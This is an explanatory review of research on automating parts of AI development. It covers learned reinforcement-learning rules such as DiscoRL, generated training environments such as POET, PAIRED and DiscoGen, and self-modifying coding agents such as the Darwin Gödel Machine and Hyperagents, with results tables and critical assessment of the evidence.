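An optimizer determines how to move the weights once the gradient is known. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a rule must also specify what the agent should learn from its experience. DQN, a hand-designed rule, trains the agent to predict how much reward will follow each action. If an action earns a reward of 2 and the highest prediction for any action in the next state is 10, DQN sets a target of 2 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9 and moves the old prediction towards it. The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

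*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a machine could learn both what to predict and how to use the predictions. Agents using a learning rule trained only on toy environments learned to play Atari video games to some extent. DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, applied the idea on a much larger scale and is the strongest evidence so far that a learned algorithm can beat hand-designed ones.

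Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how it works. Each agent outputs its policy, the probability of each action, along with a set of predictions that have no assigned meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for all of these outputs. Writing θ for the agent's weights and η for the meta-network's, the two loops are:

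```
Inner loop:  targets = meta-network(actions, rewards, predictions; η)
             change θ to bring the agent's outputs closer to the targets
Outer loop:  change η so that agents trained this way earn more reward
```

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network according to how well they do. After this discovery phase, the meta-network's weights stay fixed and it can train new agents from scratch. By then, some of the predictions had come to reflect upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be, without being designed to.

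The outer loop learned the targets, but much of the system remained hand-designed. People chose the agents' networks, the optimizer that updates their weights, the environments and the rewards. The agents also still use an ordinary estimate of future reward, in a format that people fixed. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes the estimate's 601 numerical categories and the formula that compresses large values.

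DeepMind trained two versions. Both used environments that people had designed:

| Version | Environments used to discover the rule | Held-out environments |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with varied levels), DMLab-30 (3D tasks), Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The agents were new, but the rule had been developed on the same games, so the other environments are a better test. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods across the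 benchmarks. It also worked for agents with larger networks and more data than those used in discovery.

The rule improved as the researchers added experience and used more numerous, varied and complex environments. Disco103 was stronger than Disco57, though that comparison alone can't separate the effects of the number of environments and their variety. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) cites the *Nature* article's figures for the experience and compute required. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all, and discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. The agents that trained longest ran for 200 million steps each, so Disco57 needed the experience of about three such agents per game, which is modest for a rule that can then train any number of other agents.

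Results from independent tests are more mixed. Gaspard trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN for 4 million steps on six tasks, using five agents per task. On the Atari games, the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen.

| Task | Average score with Disco103 | Average score with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
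| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN won four of the six, even though Disco103 had learned from the Atari versions of the last four games. The test used small agents and short training, very different from the conditions in which DeepMind discovered the rule, and scores varied widely between agents. The results show that the rule isn't better in every setting, but they don't contradict DeepMind's.

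Luo examined the internal memory that Disco103's meta-network carries from one update to the next while it trains an agent. In Catch, a simple game, the rule worked whether the rewards were multiplied by a thousand or by a thousandth. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, the rule no longer worked for rewards below their normal size. The memory seems to help the rule adjust to the scale of the rewards, which people often have to do by hand. In games without breaks between rounds, Disco103 beat DQN in one, 0.94 to 0.77, and lost to it in another, 0.73 to 0.96.

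One of Luo's experiments shows how easily a comparison can credit a learned rule with an effect that something else caused. Luo reversed the controls in Catch halfway through training, and Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. But DQN had a larger store of past experience and was still learning from games played under the old controls. With stores of the same size, DQN recovered slightly better. Disco103's apparent advantage came from the difference in store size, which people had chosen.

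Disco103 was also learned from agents that train alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation (2026)* points out that when two agents cooperate, each agent changes the other's problem as it learns. A rule that works well in a fixed game may therefore work poorly when the agent's partner is also learning.

Gaspard's main experiment replaced another hand-designed part, the training games, with 16 games made from random neural networks, and trained a new rule on them from scratch. Agents did better with this rule than with an untrained one on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. DQN still did better than the new rule on all six. The experiment used about 225 million steps, under 1 per cent of Disco57's total, so it can't show whether the random games or the short training limited the rule's performance.

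### Rules that a language model writes

Language models offer another route, because they can write a learning rule as code. In 2024, Sakana AI and university researchers used GPT-4 to search for loss functions for preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The loss function determines how each pair changes the model. GPT-4 proposed a loss function, the system trained a model with it and returned the score, and GPT-4 used the scores so far to propose another. The researchers singled out one called DiscoPOP, which blends the logistic and exponential functions in a proportion that depends on how strongly the model already favours the preferred answer. DiscoPOP also worked on tasks that were not used in the search, such as summarization.

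DiscoPOP, like Lion, is a formula that engineers can read and put into existing software. But GPT-4, which proposed it, had learned from human-designed loss functions, so DiscoPOP offers less evidence than DiscoRL that a machine can learn a rule from experience alone.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models (2026)* applies the approach to reinforcement learning. Each proposed rule trains agents in a fixed set of environments, and its score is:

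```
F = average over environments of (best return − L) / (U − L)
```

L and U are reference scores that put the environments on a common scale. The best return is the highest reached at any point in training, so a rule that does well briefly and then collapses can score as highly as a stable one. Comparisons between these routes are also scarce. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a "severe lack of comparison" between methods before their own study, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

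### Use in practice

Lion has replaced a hand-designed rule in at least one commercial system, the model Google uses to predict clicks on search advertisements. Elsewhere, hand-designed optimizers still dominate. Khona and colleagues describe Adam and its relatives as the most common choice for training language models. Muon is a leading alternative. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, now includes Muon, with an option taken from the Chinese company Moonshot's work. *Tucano 2 Cool (2026)* used a combination of Muon and AdamW for a set of Portuguese language models, after a trial on about 25 billion tokens showed steadier training.

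Optimizers that are themselves neural networks have seen little practical use, as Moudgil and colleagues acknowledge. VeLO took a lot of compute to train and was least reliable on large models, where a speed-up saves the most money. Newer versions take little compute to train, but they have not yet beaten Muon on models with 1.3 billion weights, let alone the 72 billion in NVIDIA's tests.

DeepMind has released Disco103 publicly, and its published uses so far are mostly in research. Language models still learn through hand-designed rules such as PPO and GRPO, according to Luo. DiscoRL therefore supports Clune's prediction on benchmarks but not yet in everyday practice. It is better evidence than the searched architectures because the rule kept its advantage in environments not used to discover it, and it improved with more training.

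## Generating training environments

DeepMind's discovered learning rule improved when researchers gave it more environments and more varied ones, but people had designed all of them. Like a shortage of data, a shortage of environments can limit learning. A robot that has mastered flat ground learns nothing from another month of walking on it. It also learns little from a course of high walls, because it fails every attempt and gets no information about what to change. It needs courses slightly beyond its current ability, and harder ones each time it improves.

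Supplying training environments by hand is slow. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers can train it in a simulator, but they may not know how the objects will usually lie, and listing every awkward arrangement may be impractical.

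Clune expected environment generation to be the hardest of his three pillars, and in 2019 it was also the least studied. There is no ready-made test of a generator's output unless someone picks a target. In a small experiment, Clune's group picked reading real handwritten digits as the target and had one network generate training images for a second. The second network learned four times faster from the generated images than from real digits, although the generated images were unrecognizable to people. Clune thought a target could help when the learner was already close to it, but that general AI would probably need open-ended generation instead.

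### POET

His group's first attempt, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), paired each environment with an agent that learns to cross it. The environments are obstacle courses in a two-dimensional simulation, and each agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A few settings describe each course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. A run begins with flat ground and an untrained agent.

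```
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    mutate:    copy some courses whose agents score at least 200,
               and change the settings of each copy slightly
    filter:    keep a copy only if the agent it starts with
               scores between 50 and 300 on it
    train:     improve every agent on its own course
    transfer:  try each agent on the other courses, and let it
               replace the resident agent wherever it does better
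```

The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. The filter therefore removes courses where the walker fails almost at once and courses it already crosses easily. Of the remaining courses, POET favours those least like earlier ones. It trains on up to 20 courses at a time and removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

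Transfers can help in ways nobody planned. In one run, an agent learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied the course and added small stumps to the copy. The agent on the new course inherited the crouch and kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tried this agent on the original flat ground, where it beat the crouching agent and replaced it. It went on to score 349, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

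Wang and colleagues then took five courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new agents directly on each one with the same training method. The best scores from five attempts per course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

A hand-designed curriculum did better, often solving targets at the lowest of three difficulty levels, but it failed at the two higher ones. It began with flat ground and raised the settings in small steps towards a target course, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. When the researchers switched off transfers, POET never solved a course at the highest level.

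These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course that it had already solved. The researchers didn't test whether POET could reach a course chosen beforehand, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee to do so. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors, whereas a whole run of POET used 256 processor cores for about ten days. POET evidently finds ways to learn difficult skills that a direct curriculum misses, but it may be an inefficient way to acquire any particular skill.

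The hand-chosen settings also limited what POET could invent. It could widen a gap, up to a fixed maximum, but it could never produce a door or a stretch of water. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang, Lehman and colleagues counted the courses that a run had created and eventually solved, excluding any that were too easy or too hard for that run's agents when they first appeared. With the original settings, the count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. They then replaced the settings with a small neural network that takes a position along the course and returns the height of the ground there. Because this network can grow, the ground can in theory take any shape. With the network, the count rose throughout the run of 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve.

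Wang and colleagues needed another way to measure novelty because they had no list of settings to compare. Enhanced POET compares courses by how the agents rank on them. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps, so the two courses count as different challenges. Novelty search had needed people to choose a descriptor for each problem, but this measure does not. On the original terrain, the new measure needed 82 per cent more computation than the hand-designed one to produce equally varied and difficult courses. Wang and colleagues still expected obstacle courses to run out of new challenges eventually, because a two-legged walker can cross only a limited range of terrain.

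### Choosing environments by regret

POET's agents each tend to specialize in one kind of course. Dennis and colleagues wanted a single agent that could handle environments it had never seen. In their main experiments, a generator places the walls, the goal and the starting point in a small grid, and an agent that sees only the squares around itself has to find the goal.

The generator needs a reward of its own. If it places walls at random, it rarely produces anything like a maze. If it earns a reward whenever the agent fails, it can simply wall off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing. The researchers' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the generator for regret, the gap between the two agents' results in the same environment:

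```
regret = reward of the second agent − reward of the agent in training
```

Suppose that an agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes. The two agents might score as follows:

| Maze | Second agent | Agent in training | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Corridor with one turn | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

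If the generator were rewarded only for the agent's failure, the winding corridor would bring it no more reward than the walled-off goal. Rewarding it for regret instead leads it to the corridor with one turn, the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Once the first agent, the one in training, has learned this maze, the regret there drops to zero and the winding corridor gives the highest reward. The difficulty rises with the agent's ability, so no one has to set limits like POET's 50 and 300.

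True regret compares the agent's performance with the best possible performance, which PAIRED only approximates by using a second agent. If a solvable maze defeats both agents, the generator gets no reward, just as with an impossible maze, so PAIRED can miss useful challenges. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three networks reach an equilibrium, the agent in training has minimized its worst-case regret, but such training doesn't always reach an equilibrium.

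The researchers tested the agents on hand-designed mazes that none of the agents had practised on. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents whose generator had tried to make them fail and 0 per cent for those trained on random layouts. In a harder maze the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. Although most attempts failed, these results are better evidence than POET's that generated environments teach skills that carry over, because the researchers did not pick the mazes from PAIRED's own successes.

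Later methods also used regret. ACCEL, from 2022, keeps the environments with the highest regret and mutates them slightly, as POET did. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites further studies in which choosing tasks that were hard but learnable made training more efficient and improved worst-case performance. In all of this work, people still decide what the generator can vary and what counts as reaching the goal.

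### Worlds written as code or learned from video

Clune wanted a way to describe environments that could express any possible environment, a property he called "Darwin Complete". He warned that a program might never find the useful ones in so large a space. Language models can write environments as code, which can describe almost anything a computer can simulate, and they help narrow the search because they have learned from human writing which tasks make sense.

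OMNI-EPIC uses a language model both to judge whether a proposed task is interesting and to write the task's code, which sets up a simulated scene and defines the reward. An agent then trains in the scene, and the result goes into an archive from which the model develops further tasks. A language model can add a moving bridge, whereas POET could only adjust a gap. People still supplied the physics simulator and the robot, so the system could not invent a task that needed a different body or different physics. Having the model write both the task and its reward also creates a new risk, since a mistake in the code can teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

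In XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world, a program creates new games by combining landscapes, objects and goals, which vary according to rules that people wrote. The agent AdA learned in a later version of XLand, whose 25 billion variants all come from one set of building blocks. This may be why AdA began to encounter less that was new to it.

A learned world model does not use hand-written rules. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says such a model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). If the model predicts the next picture from the current picture and an action, a person or an agent can move around inside its predictions as if in a video game.

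The first model in DeepMind's Genie series, from early 2024, learned how interactive environments behave from video with no record of the players' actions, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). Genie 4, which DeepMind announced in October 2026, generates photorealistic worlds from text and image prompts, and users can explore and alter these worlds in real time (Google DeepMind, *Genie 4*). Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, with live audio and editing (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

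To train in a playable scene, an agent also needs a goal and a way to tell when it has reached it. PAIRED's grid records exactly where the goal is, but in a generated video another model may have to judge from the picture whether the agent has reached the goal. The predictions can also be wrong, and if a box in the generated world passes through a wall, an agent may learn to push boxes through walls. A consumer release is good evidence that people enjoy exploring the scenes, but to show that the scenes are useful for training, researchers would have to test agents trained in them on real robots or in conventional simulators.

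### Generated AI research tasks

AI research tasks can also serve as training environments for agents that do AI research. Five earlier sets of research tasks that Goldie and colleagues reviewed contained between 7 and 75 tasks each, all built by hand. Their program, DiscoGen, assembles tasks from parts. Each task specifies a field, such as image classification, and which components of an algorithm the agent must invent, such as the loss function. It also lists some datasets for experiments and reserves others, which the agent never sees, for the final test.

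The smallest field, greenhouse gas prediction, has two components and four datasets, which is enough for 900 tasks:

```
choices of components to invent:             2² − 1 = 3
ways to divide the datasets:                 3⁴ − 2⁵ + 1 = 50
aims (performance, energy or time):          3
starting points (empty or standard code):    2
tasks:                                       3 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 900
```

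Each dataset can be used for experiments, for the final test or not at all, so four datasets give 3⁴ combinations. The formula then excludes combinations that have no dataset for experiments or none for the final test. Each additional dataset roughly triples the number of tasks. DiscoGen's 14 fields allow about 99.3 billion tasks.

That figure exaggerates the variety. About 98 per cent of the tasks belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, because it has 17 datasets to combine. The median field has about 60,000 tasks, many of which differ only in their datasets. Goldie and colleagues recommend drawing tasks equally from all the fields. But they also present some evidence of real variety, since agents that did well on one task often did poorly on another.

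DiscoBench is a small, fixed selection of these tasks for testing agents. Three open models from 2025 produced working algorithms in 52 to 66 per cent of attempts. None matched the standard human-designed algorithms overall, even though an agent could have done so by writing out the standard method.

To find out whether more varied tasks make a better research agent, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the instructions for an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. It made 30 revisions, each informed by the agent's results so far. In one version of the experiment all 30 came from the same task, and in others the program drew on 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers then rated the agents on DiscoBench using Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players:

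| Different tasks used | Rating in fields used for the revisions | Rating in held-out fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

Agents prepared on more tasks did better in both columns. On the usual Elo scale, the 102-point gain in the first column means the agent prepared on 30 tasks would win about 64 per cent of comparisons with the one prepared on a single task. In held-out fields it would win about 56 per cent, though the two agents' margins of error overlap there. Instructions based on few tasks focused on the details of those tasks, while those based on 30 gave broader advice about research.

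The ratings come from the hidden datasets. On the datasets the agents could experiment with, scores rose and fell without a clear trend, so a test without hidden data would not have shown the improvement. The experiment changed only the agent's instructions, not the model's weights, and used 30 tasks out of billions. It suggests that variety helps, but it did not test whether training a model on millions of these tasks would make it a better researcher.

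Researchers still wrote the code for each field in DiscoGen, divided it into components and collected the datasets. They estimate that adding a field takes about as much effort as adding one task to an older collection, but may yield millions of tasks.

### Environments for sale

Other developers build environments as a business. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to make environments for training and testing AI agents, and its backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). In October, the start-up Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces where agents can learn office jobs. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among the investors. These investments show that investors expect AI companies to pay for environments,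 but not how much the companies buy or how much of the building the start-ups have automated.

Such a market has good reason to exist alongside automatic generators, because POET, PAIRED and DiscoGen can produce variety with little effort only after people have supplied a simulator, a reward and a set of things to vary. Supplying these for a maze takes little expertise. A simulated accounts department takes more, because it is useful only if its tasks resemble real accounting work and its checks reward doing that work well. A language model can write a thousand different invoices in minutes, but someone who knows accounting may still have to decide which of them the agent should refuse to pay.

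## Agents that rewrite their own code

A language model's scaffold is ordinary code, and changing it takes much less compute than changing the model's architecture, learning rule or training environments, because nobody has to train the model again. A simple scaffold for a programming agent might show the model a bug report, let it read and edit files, run the program's tests and return the results. An engineer who sees the agent rewriting whole files to change a single line can add a tool that replaces just that line.

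A model that can write programs can also edit its own scaffold, including the tool it uses to make edits. Each change then affects how it makes the next one. A better editing tool may help with every later edit, but a faulty one may leave the agent unable to make further edits, even to repair the fault. Such a system therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep.

### From proof to testing

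In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict rule. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. A short summary in *2006* (2007) lists what the machine starts with: axioms describing its hardware and its own software, any available knowledge of its environment, a utility function that expresses the user's goal, and a proof searcher. The searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a possible proof and a program:

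```
repeat:
    generate the next pair (proof, program)
    if the proof shows that running the program now is worth more
       than continuing to search for a better rewrite:
           run the program, which rewrites the machine
```

Before rewriting itself, the Gödel machine must prove that waiting for another rewrite is not worthwhile. Otherwise, it might make a small improvement that blocked a larger one. This requirement let Schmidhuber show that each rewrite is globally optimal for the chosen utility function, even one that deletes the proof searcher.

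A proof might show that a new sorting routine always gives the same answer in fewer steps, but it is much harder to prove anything useful about an agent built on a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seemingly helpful tool for running tests. If the tool is tuned for one set-up, it may confuse the agent in another, and its effect also depends on the model's training. Their system therefore replaces the proof with an experiment, in which it makes the change and measures whether the agent solves more tasks.

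An experiment gives a much weaker guarantee. It covers only the tasks in the test, and luck affects the score. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will score below 44 per cent or above 56 per cent on about a third of random samples of 60 tasks. On a sample this small, a change that adds three points is hard to distinguish from one that adds nothing. A test also can't rule out that a change will lead to a dead end, which is one reason to keep earlier versions in an archive.

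### A designer that stays the same

Hu and colleagues' Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) already tested its agents and kept an archive, but the agent that designed the others never changed. GPT-4 designed agents that ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model. In each round, GPT-4 described an idea and wrote it as a single function that takes a task and returns an answer. It then checked twice that the design was new, and had up to five attempts to fix any errors. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate" and names two other systems that use it.

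After 30 rounds, the best design scored 79.4 on held-out reading questions, compared with 65.8 for the best of seven hand-designed agents. In mathematics, the scores were 53.4 and 39.0 per cent. In science, they were 34.6 and 31.6 per cent, and the difference was within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had too little scientific knowledge for any scaffold to help much. The hand-designed agents included majority vote, which beat every automatically designed scaffold on competition mathematics in the later tests by Gideoni and colleagues, so the advantage may not extend to other models and problems.

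The archive grew over the 30 rounds, but GPT-4 followed the same procedure throughout, no matter how good its designs became. Hu and colleagues pointed out that the designer is itself an agent, so the same method could in principle improve it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same program as both the designer and the agent being designed. It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Since changing an agent's code is a coding task, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at changing itself.

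```
archive = the starting agent
repeat 80 times:
    parent  = an agent from the archive, chosen at random but
              favouring high scores and few working children
    request = one new feature, proposed after a language model
              has read logs of the parent's attempts at test tasks
    child   = a copy of the parent, to which the parent adds the feature
    test the child on coding tasks
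    if the child runs and can still edit code:
           add it to the archive
```

The system tests each child on 10 tasks first, and on 50 more only if the child can still edit code. It tests the most promising children on another 140. This saves money, because only 51 per cent of the children in the main run could still edit code.

The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

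| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, as GPT-4 did in ADAS, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when the agents modified themselves. More than half of the improvement on each benchmark was therefore possible without self-modification.

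The version without an archive barely improved, but this exaggerates the archive's importance, because that version had to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. The version that always built on the best agent is a fairer comparison, and it finished 8 to 10 points behind the full system. This supports the stepping-stone argument, as does the fact that two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The table gives only one score per version. The standard deviation across three runs of the full system on Polyglot was 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gaps, although the reduced versions may vary more.

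Most of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view selected lines instead of whole files and to replace a specific piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

The scores in the table come from tasks that the system used to select agents. Most of the full Polyglot benchmark played no part in selection. The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run reached 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, although it had never been tested on it during the search. On SWE-bench, the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent.

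Results with other models were just as uneven. The best scaffold from the SWE-bench search, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The scaffold from the Polyglot search, which had tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the two Claude models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. The small gains on Polyglot suggest that its scaffold mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the improvements are general.

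The best agent compared well with agents designed by people. On SWE-bench, it roughly matched the leading open-source agent among those whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but it fell short of the best closed-source agents. On Polyglot, it did much better than Aider, a coding agent that people had developed against that benchmark for over a year. A single run of the self-improvement process took about two weeks.

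Other researchers have varied the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Editing the procedure that proposes changes

People wrote an important part of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what to improve. In this step, a language model receives a fixed prompt along with the agent's code, a log of one attempt at a task, the agent's answer, and the hidden tests with their results. The model must propose one improvement that would help with coding in general, written as a request that a software engineer could follow. The agent can rewrite its own code to carry out the request, but it can't change how the system generates requests.

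This works for coding because the agent's job and self-modification require similar skills. If the job were writing poetry, better poems would not make the agent any better at editing Python. *Hyperagents*, by researchers at Meta and several universities, removes this dependence. Each hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the job, and a meta agent that proposes and makes changes. The meta agent can edit both parts, including itself. In simplified notation, the three systems create a new agent as follows:

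```
ADAS:                  child = first_designer.modify(archive)
Darwin Gödel Machine:  child = parent.modify(parent, fixed_prompt(parent))
Hyperagents:           child = parent.modify(parent, archive)
```

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends the task to a language model and returns the reply. Its meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier results, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

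The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. It gives each agent a weight based on its score α and its number of working children n:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − m)))  ×  1 / (1 + n)
m      = average score of the three best agents
```

An agent's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so m is 0.5. If they have three, one and no children respectively, their weights are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.27. The weakest agent is the most likely parent, with a 38 per cent chance, because it has no children yet. If none of them had children, the best agent would be the most likely parent, with a 49 per cent chance.

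The researchers ran every method five times, for 100 rounds each time. In each run, the agents had to improve both at predicting whether major machine learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper and at writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agents had to write rewards to make the robot walk forward. In the held-out test, they had to write a reward to make it raise its body as high as possible.

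| Method | Paper review, held-out score | Robot reward design, held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand for these jobs | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Hyperagents, but the first meta agent makes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
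| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The figures for the search methods are medians, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The existing human designs are a published AI reviewer and a reward function that simply rewards height.

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates how much the agent improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the scoring program couldn't read them. The underlying model may have been able to judge papers reasonably well from the start. In one run, a version that accepted 94 per cent of the papers got 52 per cent right, which implies that accepting every paper would score about 0.5. Much of the rise therefore only brought the agent to a score it could have got by accepting everything.

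The format problem also affects the controls, where a median of 0.0 probably means that most runs never produced readable answers. Agents that failed a short first test on either task were not fully evaluated on either, so a formatting error in the reviews could hold back the robot work too. Hyperagents did significantly better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine and both reduced versions. This is good evidence that an editable procedure and an archive help a system overcome a poor start, but weaker evidence that they produce better reviewers once the format is right.

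The most useful comparison is with the customized Darwin Gödel Machine, whose fixed prompt people had rewritten to suit these jobs. Hyperagents had a higher median in both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only five runs per method, the test can detect only large and consistent differences. The result suggests that an editable procedure can do about as well as one that people have adapted, while saving them the work of adapting it.

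The scores on the robot test only partly show how differently the robots behaved. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can and keep standing, which earns 0.348. Jumping takes it higher, but it has to crouch first, and a reward for height alone discourages crouching. This makes the problem deceptive, like the maze in the novelty search experiments. The agents from Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while those from the customized system often wrote rewards that led only to standing.

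On coding, the general, editable procedure in Hyperagents showed no clear advantage over the one people had designed for coding in the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems used the same models and ran for 80 rounds. Hyperagents rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Hyperagents gained slightly more but started and finished lower.

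### Whether a better improver carries over

A higher task score doesn't show that a system has become better at improving itself. To measure this separately, *Hyperagents* defines improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent that can no longer change makes up to k new task agents, and the measure is how much the best of them gains:

```
imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent
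```

The researchers took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and gave them an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They chose hyperagents whose descendants had improved most quickly, even if other agents had scored higher. They then transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, and allowed 50 attempts:

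| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that proposes changes. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 in the same test. These results are the clearest evidence so far that a system can learn an improvement procedure useful in a different field.

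The learned procedures included a performance tracker, which compared recent scores with earlier ones, and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one run, the stored notes described version 55 as the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, and version 64 as better balanced. When a later correction went too far and the agent accepted almost everything, the notes described the problem and a new approach.

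The grading agents also started at 0.0 because of their output format. A meta agent that tracks scores can quickly detect that every answer is failing and fix the format, which the original meta agent usually didn't manage in 50 attempts. Detecting and fixing such a failure is a real skill, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.62 came from fixing the format and how much from better grading methods.

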